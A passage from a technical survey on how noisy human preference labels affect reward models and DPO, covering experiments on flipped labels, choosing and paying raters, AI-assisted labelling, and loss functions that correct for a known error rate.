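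Experiments confirm that accuracy can hide much of the damage. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. The researchers' description of the datasets as "extremely noise invariant" overstates their robustness, because guessing already scores 50 per cent. A model that keeps 79 per cent of a peak accuracy of 70 per cent scores about 55 per cent, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

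The shrinkage did improve calibration on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward models had been overconfident, and the flips partly offset their overconfidence.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the margins directly, using 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halves when 16 per cent of labels are flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33 per cent are flipped for one with 2 billion. The formula above predicts halving at 25 per cent for near-ties and at a lower rate for clear pairs, so the larger model kept more of its margin than expected. The formula assumes that a model has matched the label frequencies exactly, which a single pass through the data does not guarantee.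 The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10 per cent flips and 4.5 points at 30 per cent, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would probably not notice the shrinking margin.

As flipped labels weakened the signal, the smaller model's scores depended more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. Random errors can therefore strengthen an existing bias towards long responses, even though the errors themselves do not favour them.

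Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the choices with a model trained on unflipped labels. With the original labels, the gain over random choice was 0.335, which is inflated because the same model chose and graded the responses. The gain fell to about zero when 50 per cent of the labels were flipped, which leaves no information in them. Yet every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates rose. The highest score in a larger set tends to be higher even if the scores are unrelated to quality, so a rising reward is weak evidence of better responses.

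### When the order fails too

Random errors preserve the order of responses only under conditions that real training often violates, one of which is having enough labels. For near-ties, a label with error rate $\varepsilon$ carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information about the margin as a clean one, and the fraction is even smaller for clear pairs. Matching the precision of clean labels takes at least 1.6 times as many labels at a 10 per cent error rate, 2.8 times at 20 per cent, 6.3 times at 30 per cent, 25 times at 40 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent.

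Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived a similar rule for DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They represent each prompt by the vector the language model computes for it. These vectors form two clusters on a sphere, according to which of two possible answers is correct. Early in training, the boundary the model learns depends on the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. On average, flips multiply this difference by $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its direction, and sampling error shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows. The model learns nearly the right boundary as long as the difference is large compared with the sampling error.

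Their theorem covers a limited number of training steps and error rates up to

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ here measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, the chance of misordering a new pair is, with high probability, at most $c\,\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $c$ is a constant. This bound does not contain $\varepsilon$, so flips do little damage until they approach the limit. Keeping the guarantee requires $N$ to grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, expected accuracy falls almost in a straight line towards 50 per cent.

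Im and Li tested this with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of statements about AI behaviour. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains struck without communication. The 8-billion model's vectors for the two answers were 5.1 apart on the first set and 18.3 apart on the second, and it stayed accurate up to a higher flip rate on the second. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the answers further and stayed accurate at higher flip rates, while the smaller model did worst. Developers could measure separation in advance to judge how much a dataset needs correcting. But the test answers were only a few tokens long, so the result may not apply to essays or proofs.

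Many labels do not help if the reward model memorises each one instead of averaging over similar pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels. Larger models have more capacity to do this, but the evidence on size is mixed. On HH-RLHF with 30 per cent of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept 79 per cent of its accuracy, while two much smaller models kept 89 and 90 per cent. The chat version of the same Llama model kept 93 per cent, although its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset. In Wu's experiment, the larger model was more robust.

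Even with unlimited labels, random errors can also reverse a ranking, because one large margin is compressed more than two smaller margins with the same total. Suppose four answers to one prompt have true rewards of 5, 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and raters compare the first with the fourth, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the learned scores are 1.36, 2.09, 1.05 and 0. The second-best answer ranks first because its score is the sum of two smaller margins, while the best answer's score comes from one large margin limited by the ceiling.

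Error rates that vary with content are probably the most common problem. Suppose raters misjudge correctness 40 per cent of the time but politeness only 5 per cent. If the reward model learns each quality from pairs that differ only in that quality, a true margin of 2.20 for correctness becomes 0.32, and a true margin of 1 for politeness becomes 0.89. The model then scores a polite wrong answer above a blunt correct one, although raters judged both qualities better than chance. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with an average error rate when the rate varies between samples, but that requires the variation to be unrelated to content.

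Real errors seem to depend on content, as the lower agreement on hard comparisons suggested. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flips whose probability depends on the pair and found that the performance of DPO and a related method, SimPO, dropped rapidly as flips became more common. Wu flipped the labels on 30 per cent of pairs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while choosing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that the model learns mostly from close calls. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry gradient, which gives the most weight to wrong labels on clear pairs, so the result needs independent replication.

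### From wrong labels to a worse policy

An early measurement of the effect on the policy itself comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Their policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. A T5-XXL reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of error:

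- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability $\sigma(m/\gamma)$, so most errors fall on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and prefers the response with the higher result, which also concentrates errors on close pairs.

They tuned each kind of noise to produce error rates between 5 and 50 per cent, trained the policy with DPO, and measured how often the gold model rated its responses above those of the original policy. Below 30 per cent errors, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The often quoted figure of 30 points therefore applies only when the labels are nearly random. Training with 45 per cent errors still produced a win rate above one half, but training with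 50 per cent made the policy slightly worse. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal error rates. A win rate records only which response is better, so it would not show whether flipped labels had also distorted the size of the rewards.

A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the harm. Neither did more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and heavy dropout made the harm worse. Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs to which the gold model gave similar scores. Keeping only pairs with at least 80 per cent confidence improved the policy when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, even though this removed more than half the data. It did not help with random noise, because the error rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same.

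That finding applies to only one kind of filter. A confidence threshold of 50 per cent removed nothing, so the filter evidently used the size of the gold margin and ignored whether the recorded label agreed with it. Random flips are equally common at every margin, so such a filter can't separate them from correct labels. Comparing each label with a trusted model's prediction could expose many random flips on clear pairs. Developers would also have to estimate confidence without a gold reward model.

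The T5 models were small and already dated in 2024. In most later tests on larger models, moderate random errors also did limited damage, though none of these tests used exactly the same design. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on graded preferences, replacing some labels with random ones. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 80.4 per cent with a quarter of the labels random, close to the result with none, and 75.7 per cent with half random. Making half the labels random is roughly equivalent to flipping 25 per cent of them.

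Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 preference labels for responses from language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Between 5 and 38 per cent of the labels were wrong, with the errors concentrated on pairs of similar quality. They compared Bradley–Terry models with ordinary classifiers that predict whether a response won from that response alone. When they used the scores to choose the best of 500 responses, the Bradley–Terry models did better if fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

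### What more labels can repair

The largest of these experiments also varied the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the new policy and the old one. Replacing the exact labels with noisy ones changed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels, but the gain still followed the same trend. The curve explained about 95 to 96 per cent of the variation, down from 99 per cent with exact labels. They tested noise only on reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and for the smaller one a plain $\log M$ curve fitted equally well.

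This is consistent with the steep losses that Gao and colleagues measured, which occurred above 40 per cent errors. At 34 per cent, their curve was still much flatter. The scaling study also tested how the gain grows with more data, and performance can follow the same growth curve at a lower level. Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors fell mainly on near-ties. The ordinary loss is based on the same model and, with enough such labels, recovers the true margins. Uniform flips at the same rate would have limited every learned margin to 0.68.

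The logarithm may explain why policies could tolerate moderate noise and then fail abruptly. If the only effect of uniform flips were to multiply the effective number of labels by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, a 30 per cent error rate would turn 300,000 labels into 48,000 and lower $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 8 per cent, from 3.55 to 3.28. At 49 per cent errors, only 120 effective labels would remain. This calculation is rough, since Aouad and colleagues did not test uniform flips, and it counts only the loss of information. It leaves out the ceiling on the margin, which at a 20 per cent error rate stays at 1.39 however many labels the developers collect. Removing that ceiling requires a loss function that accounts for the error rate.

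## Choosing who labels: experts, crowd workers and AI assistance

A project's choice of raters determines much of its label error rate before training starts. The same budget can pay for many labels from crowd workers, fewer from experts, several labels on each pair, or labels from people using AI tools.

If errors are random, the choice between experts and crowd workers is mostly a matter of price. Since the information in a label is roughly proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, one expert label is worth

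$$\left(\frac{1-2\varepsilon_{\text{expert}}}{1-2\varepsilon_{\text{crowd}}}\right)^2$$

crowd labels.

| Crowd error rate | Expert error rate 0.05 | Expert error rate 0.1 | Expert error rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 16 | 9.0 |

Suppose an expert errs on 10 per cent of pairs and charges ten times the crowd rate. The expert is worse value than crowd workers who err on 30 per cent of pairs, but better value than those who err on 40 per cent. This comparison does not hold when most crowd workers make the same mistake, because collecting more of their labels only reinforces it.

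While new pairs are available, labelling them is usually better for training than collecting repeated labels on one pair. Suppose each rater independently reverses the correct label 20 per cent of the time. A majority of three is then wrong on 10.4 per cent of pairs, which makes it worth 0.63 of a clean label. Three single labels on different pairs are together worth 1.08 clean labels, and they cover more prompts. Repeated labels are more useful in test sets, where each label has to be right, and for estimating each rater's reliability.

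Agreement scores can also mislead. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar labels on each pair and dropped pairs with widely split labels. Cohen's kappa rose to 0.843, but this filtering would raise agreement even among random labels.

A project can also choose which pairs to have labelled. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports better results from labelling pairs with small predicted margins, and from spending more of the budget in early rounds. The experiments used synthetic labels, and every pair cost the same. People make more mistakes on close pairs and may need longer to judge them, so the gain could be smaller with human raters.

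### Mistakes that experts catch

The case for paying more for labelers is clearest when answers contain factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions. Some versions contained factual errors and others spelling or grammar mistakes, and each came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Crowd workers with strong track records, 377 in all, made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200.

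The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. An answer rated $d$ points above another is predicted to win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their contests, counting a tie as half a win. Crowd workers' choices put long correct answers only 66 points above long answers with several major errors, for a predicted share of 59 per cent. Experts' choices put them 270 points above, for a predicted share of 83 per cent. Crowd workers even rated the long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970, while experts rated the short correct answers higher, by 1029 to 892.

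Asking crowd workers about accuracy alone did not help them spot errors. Their accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors.

The experts were not specialists in the subjects, and the questions required no special knowledge, so they may simply have read more carefully than the crowd workers. They rated answers with one minor error, such as an invented name, only 25 points below correct ones. That gap is too small to interpret, because some versions of the answers appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons. Crowd workers could probably have caught many of the major errors with a search engine and an incentive to use it.

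### One dataset, two groups of raters

The MultiPref dataset allows a larger comparison. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses based on 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to test a way of learning from the strength of preferences. Each pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowd workers and two from experts, defined here as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The 227 raters compared responses from six language models on a five-point scale, and about a quarter of their labels are ties.

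*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) presents a method that sends each pair to either a human or a language model for labelling. Miranda and colleagues built the MultiPref dataset for this work. They train a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mix of human and AI labels, then choose the mix with the best predicted performance. Such a method's estimate of the value of human labels may depend on which people supplied them.

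Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within each group do not vary. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who labelled each pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, counting a tie as a third answer. Two people guessing, with roughly the same answer frequencies as the experts, would disagree about 64 per cent of the time. About half the pairs therefore have no expert majority, and the expert label for those pairs depends on a tie-breaking rule.

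Jha's main analysis avoids tie-breaking rules by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4 per cent. Jha describes 9.2 per cent as a floor, since unanimous pairs tend to be easier. Across the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent depending on the tie-breaking rule. The 2.5 per cent comes from treating every split group as a tie, which leaves the same reversals, about 265, as a share of all 10,461 pairs.

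Random error could explain much of this. Suppose experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, nobody called a tie, and every rater erred independently on 18 per cent of pairs. Two groups that were each unanimous would then name opposite winners about 9 per cent of the time. The assumed 18 per cent is close to the 16 per cent error rate implied by agreement among the InstructGPT contractors. Randomly splitting the four labels on each pair into two groups and recounting the reversals would show how much of the 9.2 per cent expertise might explain. Jha found a similar figure in MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5 per cent of 246 unanimous cases.

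Despite the reversals, both groups ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, partly by luck. The change in a model's win rate from one group to the other had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and the change in the gap between two models had one of about 2.6. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38 per cent chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one of the six models changed position 28 per cent of the time. The estimated probability of such a change is 86 per cent for ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, and over 99.9 per cent for twenty. These projections assume that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which can't be tested properly with only six models.

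Differences between raters can change what a reward model learns even when they don't change how chatbots rank. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions. On 50 of them, the first chatbot is correct but blunt, while the second is fluent but wrong. On the other 50, they swap roles. Experts always choose the correct answer, and crowd workers always choose the fluent one. The two groups disagree on every pair, yet both rank the chatbots as tied, with 50 wins each. A reward model trained on the expert labels learns to reward correctness, while one trained on the crowd labels learns to reward fluency.

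The difference arises because each label enters the training loss separately, so opposite errors cancel only if they are unrelated to anything the reward model can detect in the text. Jha tested only language models used as judges, and presents the effect on reward models as a conjecture.

### When experts disagree

Experts are less useful for providing correct labels when they hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 language model responses on eight factors, after the psychiatrists had practised with the scales together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are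 conventionally considered poor.

The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 on this factor. A more lenient colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews showed that the gap came from different standards. The strict psychiatrist gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both standards are defensible, but an average score of 3 represents neither. The raters also disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention-deficit disorder, although the stakes are higher for suicide.

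The low correlation somewhat overstates how much raters would disagree on preference pairs. It includes disagreement from constant differences in strictness, which disappear when each rater only picks the better of two responses. Differences over what matters most would remain. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with varied backgrounds, so their study shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are.

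The coffee advice and the dispute over boundaries need different remedies. Evidence can settle whether ten cups a day is a good way to deal with stress, so a rater with more knowledge or time is more likely to be right. People disagree about how much an AI should say about its own limits, and more expertise may not resolve that, so the project has to choose a standard or keep the different views separate. Choosing a standard sometimes gives raters something they can check. For example, once the instructions require every response to state that it comes from an AI, a crowd worker can apply the rule as well as a psychiatrist.

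### Labels made with AI help

AI tools should therefore help most with questions whose answers can be checked. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million for training. Fewer than 20 trained raters verified a small part of the data, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. The raters had to use a search engine to check factual claims and ask a language model to run any code. They could also consult other models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

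The researchers then relabelled these verified pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

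These percentages measure agreement with the project's own gold labels, not accuracy. People using search engines and language models produced those labels, so methods that combine people and models have an advantage. The method in the last row has a further advantage because its models could copy how the project had labelled similar pairs. Still, adding language models to human work raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs and only 1 point on subjective ones, as one would expect if the tools mainly help with checking.

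A less circular test compared reward models trained on data that humans had checked in different ways. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. Adding model-written notes on what a good answer required raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and AI tools raised it to 74.2. Models trained on the three batches of data before checking had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the largest probably is not. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do much better on checkable questions.

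AI help can introduce its own bias. To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models mark some responses as correct or incorrect before the raters judged them. A rater who sees a verdict first may adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this effect with 410 people who assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama worked no faster than the others but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels. When the researchers treated the assisted labels as the truth, the language models appeared to perform better.

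The failure rate on basic comprehension checks did not change significantly, so they would not have exposed the problem. Experience does not necessarily make people more sceptical, either. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that annotators who at first questioned a model's suggestions grew more comfortable with them over time.

Language models also agree with some raters more than others. Jha had three models judge MultiPref pairs with the responses shown in both orders. Swapping the responses reversed the models' choice on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. Where the order did not change their answer, the models agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

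A simple safeguard is to record each rater's own label before showing any AI suggestion, and to keep both that label and the final one. Leaving a random share of pairs without AI help would show how far the suggestions shift the results. Showing raters evidence they can inspect, such as a source or a program's output, is probably safer than showing them a verdict.

### Choosing which rater to ask

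A project can also send each pair to the rater most likely to judge it well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let a rater's reliability vary from pair to pair. If $m$ is the true margin and $b_j$ is the reliability of rater $j$ on this pair, the rater chooses the better response with probability

$$\sigma\big(b_j(y_1,y_2)\,m\big).$$

A rater with $b_j=0$ guesses, and one with a very large $b_j$ is almost always right. Four simulated raters with different specialties provided labels for training agents on two control tasks. Asking a random rater produced an average final reward of 259 for a simulated walker, compared with 890 from asking the most expert one. For balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756, but results varied so much over five runs that this gain is less certain. The algorithm was given each rater's exact reliability on each pair,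 which a real project would have to estimate.

Some pairs fell outside every rater's specialty. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours made this less common, but it lowered the reward on the pole task, possibly because comparing similar behaviours gave the reward model little information.

A less reliable rater can be more informative than a more reliable one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that mistakes can reveal the size of the margin between two options. Suppose a learner already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the margin is 0.5 or 2. A perfectly reliable rater chooses A in either case, so the learner gains nothing by asking. A rater with $b=1$ chooses A 62 per cent of the time if the margin is 0.5 and 88 per cent if it is 2. A few dozen answers from such raters would usually distinguish the two cases.

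In general, one answer carries Fisher information about the margin equal to

$$b^2\,\sigma(bm)\,\big(1-\sigma(bm)\big).$$

For a margin of 1, one comparison gives Fisher information of 0.20 about that margin when the rater's consistency is $b=1$. The information peaks at 0.44 near $b=2.4$ and falls to 0.005 at $b=10$. The most informative rater for this margin gets the comparison wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

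Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters with known reliabilities between 0 and 4. For each question, their method asked the rater whose answer would most reduce the expected error in the learned reward. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable rater. The method asked reliable raters at first, to learn which option was better, and then noisier ones, to learn by how much.

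The argument applies only to mistakes that become rarer as the margin grows. If a rater misclicks on a fifth of pairs regardless of the margin, those errors give no information about its size. Estimating the margin also requires knowing $b$, because a low $b$ and a small margin produce the same split of answers. It may be simpler to get the same information by asking a reliable rater how much better one response is than the other.

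*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers what raters cost and when to ask them. At each step, the learner either acts and earns a reward it cannot observe, or pays a rater to compare two items. It keeps a probability for each possible set of rewards, simulates what could follow each option, and chooses the option with the highest expected total reward. In a simulated task, the learner recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were relevant. It earned more reward than learners that gathered all their labels before making recommendations, and more than a version that could not choose which professor to ask.

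One professor guessed at random, one had a reliability of 0.01, and one had a reliability of 50. Freedman and colleagues note that the second could sometimes be more informative than the third, for the reason given above. But at a reliability of 0.01, a two-point difference in relevance would raise the second professor's chance of choosing the more relevant option only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Detecting that change would take tens of thousands of answers, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps. The benefit of choosing a professor probably came mostly from avoiding the two who answered at random or nearly so.

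All three studies tested their methods on simulated problems with one true reward. On contested questions, choosing a rater would also mean choosing whose values to learn.

### Paying for careful work

Raters' reliability depends partly on their effort, which a project can influence through pay. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare bonus schemes for a company that cannot observe effort directly. The company checks $n$ labels from each rater and measures how often they match an expert's label or the rater's own earlier one. A threshold scheme pays a fixed bonus if the match rate is high enough, while a linear scheme pays in proportion to the match rate.

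Both schemes leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the threshold scheme and $1/n$ under the linear one, and no other contract improves on the $1/n$ rate. Checking four times as many labels therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter under the linear scheme, but only to slightly less than half under the threshold scheme. These rates apply when the company checks many labels, so either scheme could be better when it checks only a few. If experts must check several hundred labels per rater to get a reliable result, the company could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

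Either bonus pays raters for matching, whether or not they worked carefully. On checkable questions with accurate gold labels, the match rate is a reasonable measure of care. On contested questions, a bonus for agreeing with an expert pays raters to guess the expert's opinion and hides disagreements that the project may need to know about.

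## Loss functions for a known error rate

A developer who has estimated the error rate, for example from gold labels, can build it into the loss. There are three established ways to do this, all of which assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ of being flipped.

Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the response recorded as the winner. For a reward model, $m=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$. DPO uses the implicit reward instead, so $m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The ordinary loss on one pair is $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ in both cases, so each formula below applies to both.

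### Three formulas

The most direct approach is to maximise the probability of the label in the data, counting both ways it could have arisen. Either the rater meant it, or the rater meant the opposite and the label flipped:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{exact}}(m)=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Christiano and colleagues used this likelihood in 2017 with $\varepsilon=0.05$. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Copas on logistic regression.

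Label smoothing changes the target instead. The model should give the recorded winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, not 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}(m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

The last step uses the identity $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. Eric Mitchell proposed this loss in a 2023 note, and it became known as conservative DPO (cDPO). Wang and colleagues used it for reward models in 2024. By Jensen's inequality, the cDPO loss is never smaller than the exact loss.

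Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. Such a loss $\hat{\mathcal L}$ has to satisfy two equations, one for each label the rater might have meant:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat{\mathcal L}(m)+\varepsilon\hat{\mathcal L}(-m)=\ell(m),\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\hat{\mathcal L}(-m)+\varepsilon\hat{\mathcal L}(m)=\ell(-m).$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

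$$\hat{\mathcal L}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The unbiased loss, applied to DPO's implicit rewards, is called robust DPO (rDPO). It rewards the margin, whereas label smoothing penalizes it. The formulas look similar enough that papers confuse them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which makes it label smoothing.

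Take a pair with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a margin of 2 in favour of the recorded winner. The ordinary loss is 0.127 and the exact loss is 0.317. The smoothed loss is $0.127+0.2\times2=0.527$, and the unbiased loss is $0.127-\tfrac{0.2}{0.6}\times2=-0.540$. If the label had flipped, the margin in favour of the recorded winner would have been −2 and the unbiased loss 2.794. The average is

$$0.8\times(-0.540)+0.2\times2.794=0.127,$$

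the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. The same average is 0.514 for the exact loss and 0.767 for the smoothed one.

This difference is harmless for the exact likelihood, although Chowdhury and colleagues count it as a drawback of both rivals. Training depends on where the loss has its minimum, not on its value there. With enough labels, the exact loss is lowest when the model predicts the true preference probabilities. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves this for a version in which $\varepsilon$ can differ between pairs.

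### How hard each label pulls

The gradient weight, $-d\mathcal L/dm$, says how strongly a label pushes the margin towards its recorded winner. The four weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad & \sigma(-m)\\
\text{exact:}\quad & \sigma(-m)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon}\\
\text{smoothed:}\quad & \sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\\
\text{unbiased:}\quad & \sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.
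\end{aligned}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$ they take these values:

| Margin for the recorded winner | Ordinary | Exact | Smoothed | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

When a label contradicts a confident model, the exact likelihood treats it as a probable flip and gives it almost no weight. This reduces the effect of flipped labels when the model is right, but it also reduces the effect of correct labels when the model is confidently wrong, so a mistake from early in training can persist.

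The unbiased loss gives every label more weight, whether it is right or wrong. On a clear pair where the model starts at a margin of zero and 20% of labels are flipped, the average push towards the better response is $(0.8-0.2)\times0.83=0.5$, the same as the ordinary loss would give with clean labels. With the same 20% flipped, the ordinary loss gives 0.3 and smoothing gives 0.18.

The drawback of the unbiased loss is its high variance. On the pair above, the loss has a standard deviation of 1.3 at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 4.9 at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that omitting the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But this shrinks the average signal and the noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

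### Many similar pairs, or one label each

With enough similar pairs, a reward model can match the recorded frequencies. In the earlier example, flips turned a true preference of 90 per cent into a recorded share of 74 per cent, so the model learned a margin of 1.05 under the ordinary loss instead of 2.20. The exact and unbiased losses both recover 2.20. Smoothing can make a model less overconfident, but it worsens the shrinkage because it applies the flips a second time. The learned margin falls to 0.59. The labels already have an error rate of 0.2, and smoothing raises the effective rate to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0.32$, which lowers the ceiling on the margin from 1.39 to 0.75.

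With only one label per pair, a large model can fit each pair separately. Smoothing then stops the margin from growing past the point where $\sigma(-m)=\varepsilon$, which is $m=\ln 4=1.39$ for $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the label is wrong, the model still learns the wrong order, but by a limited margin. In DPO with $\beta=0.1$, a margin of $\ln 4$ still allows training to multiply the odds of the recorded winner by $4^{10}$, about a million.

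The unbiased loss on a single pair has no minimum. Its gradient weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is a third in this example, so the loss falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows. If the label is wrong, training keeps raising the worse response's reward relative to the better one's, with a larger gradient than the ordinary loss would give. Unbiasedness doesn't prevent this, because the errors from flipped and unflipped labels cancel only on average, and training uses just one label for each pair. The errors can cancel across pairs that the model treats as similar, but not if it memorises each pair separately.

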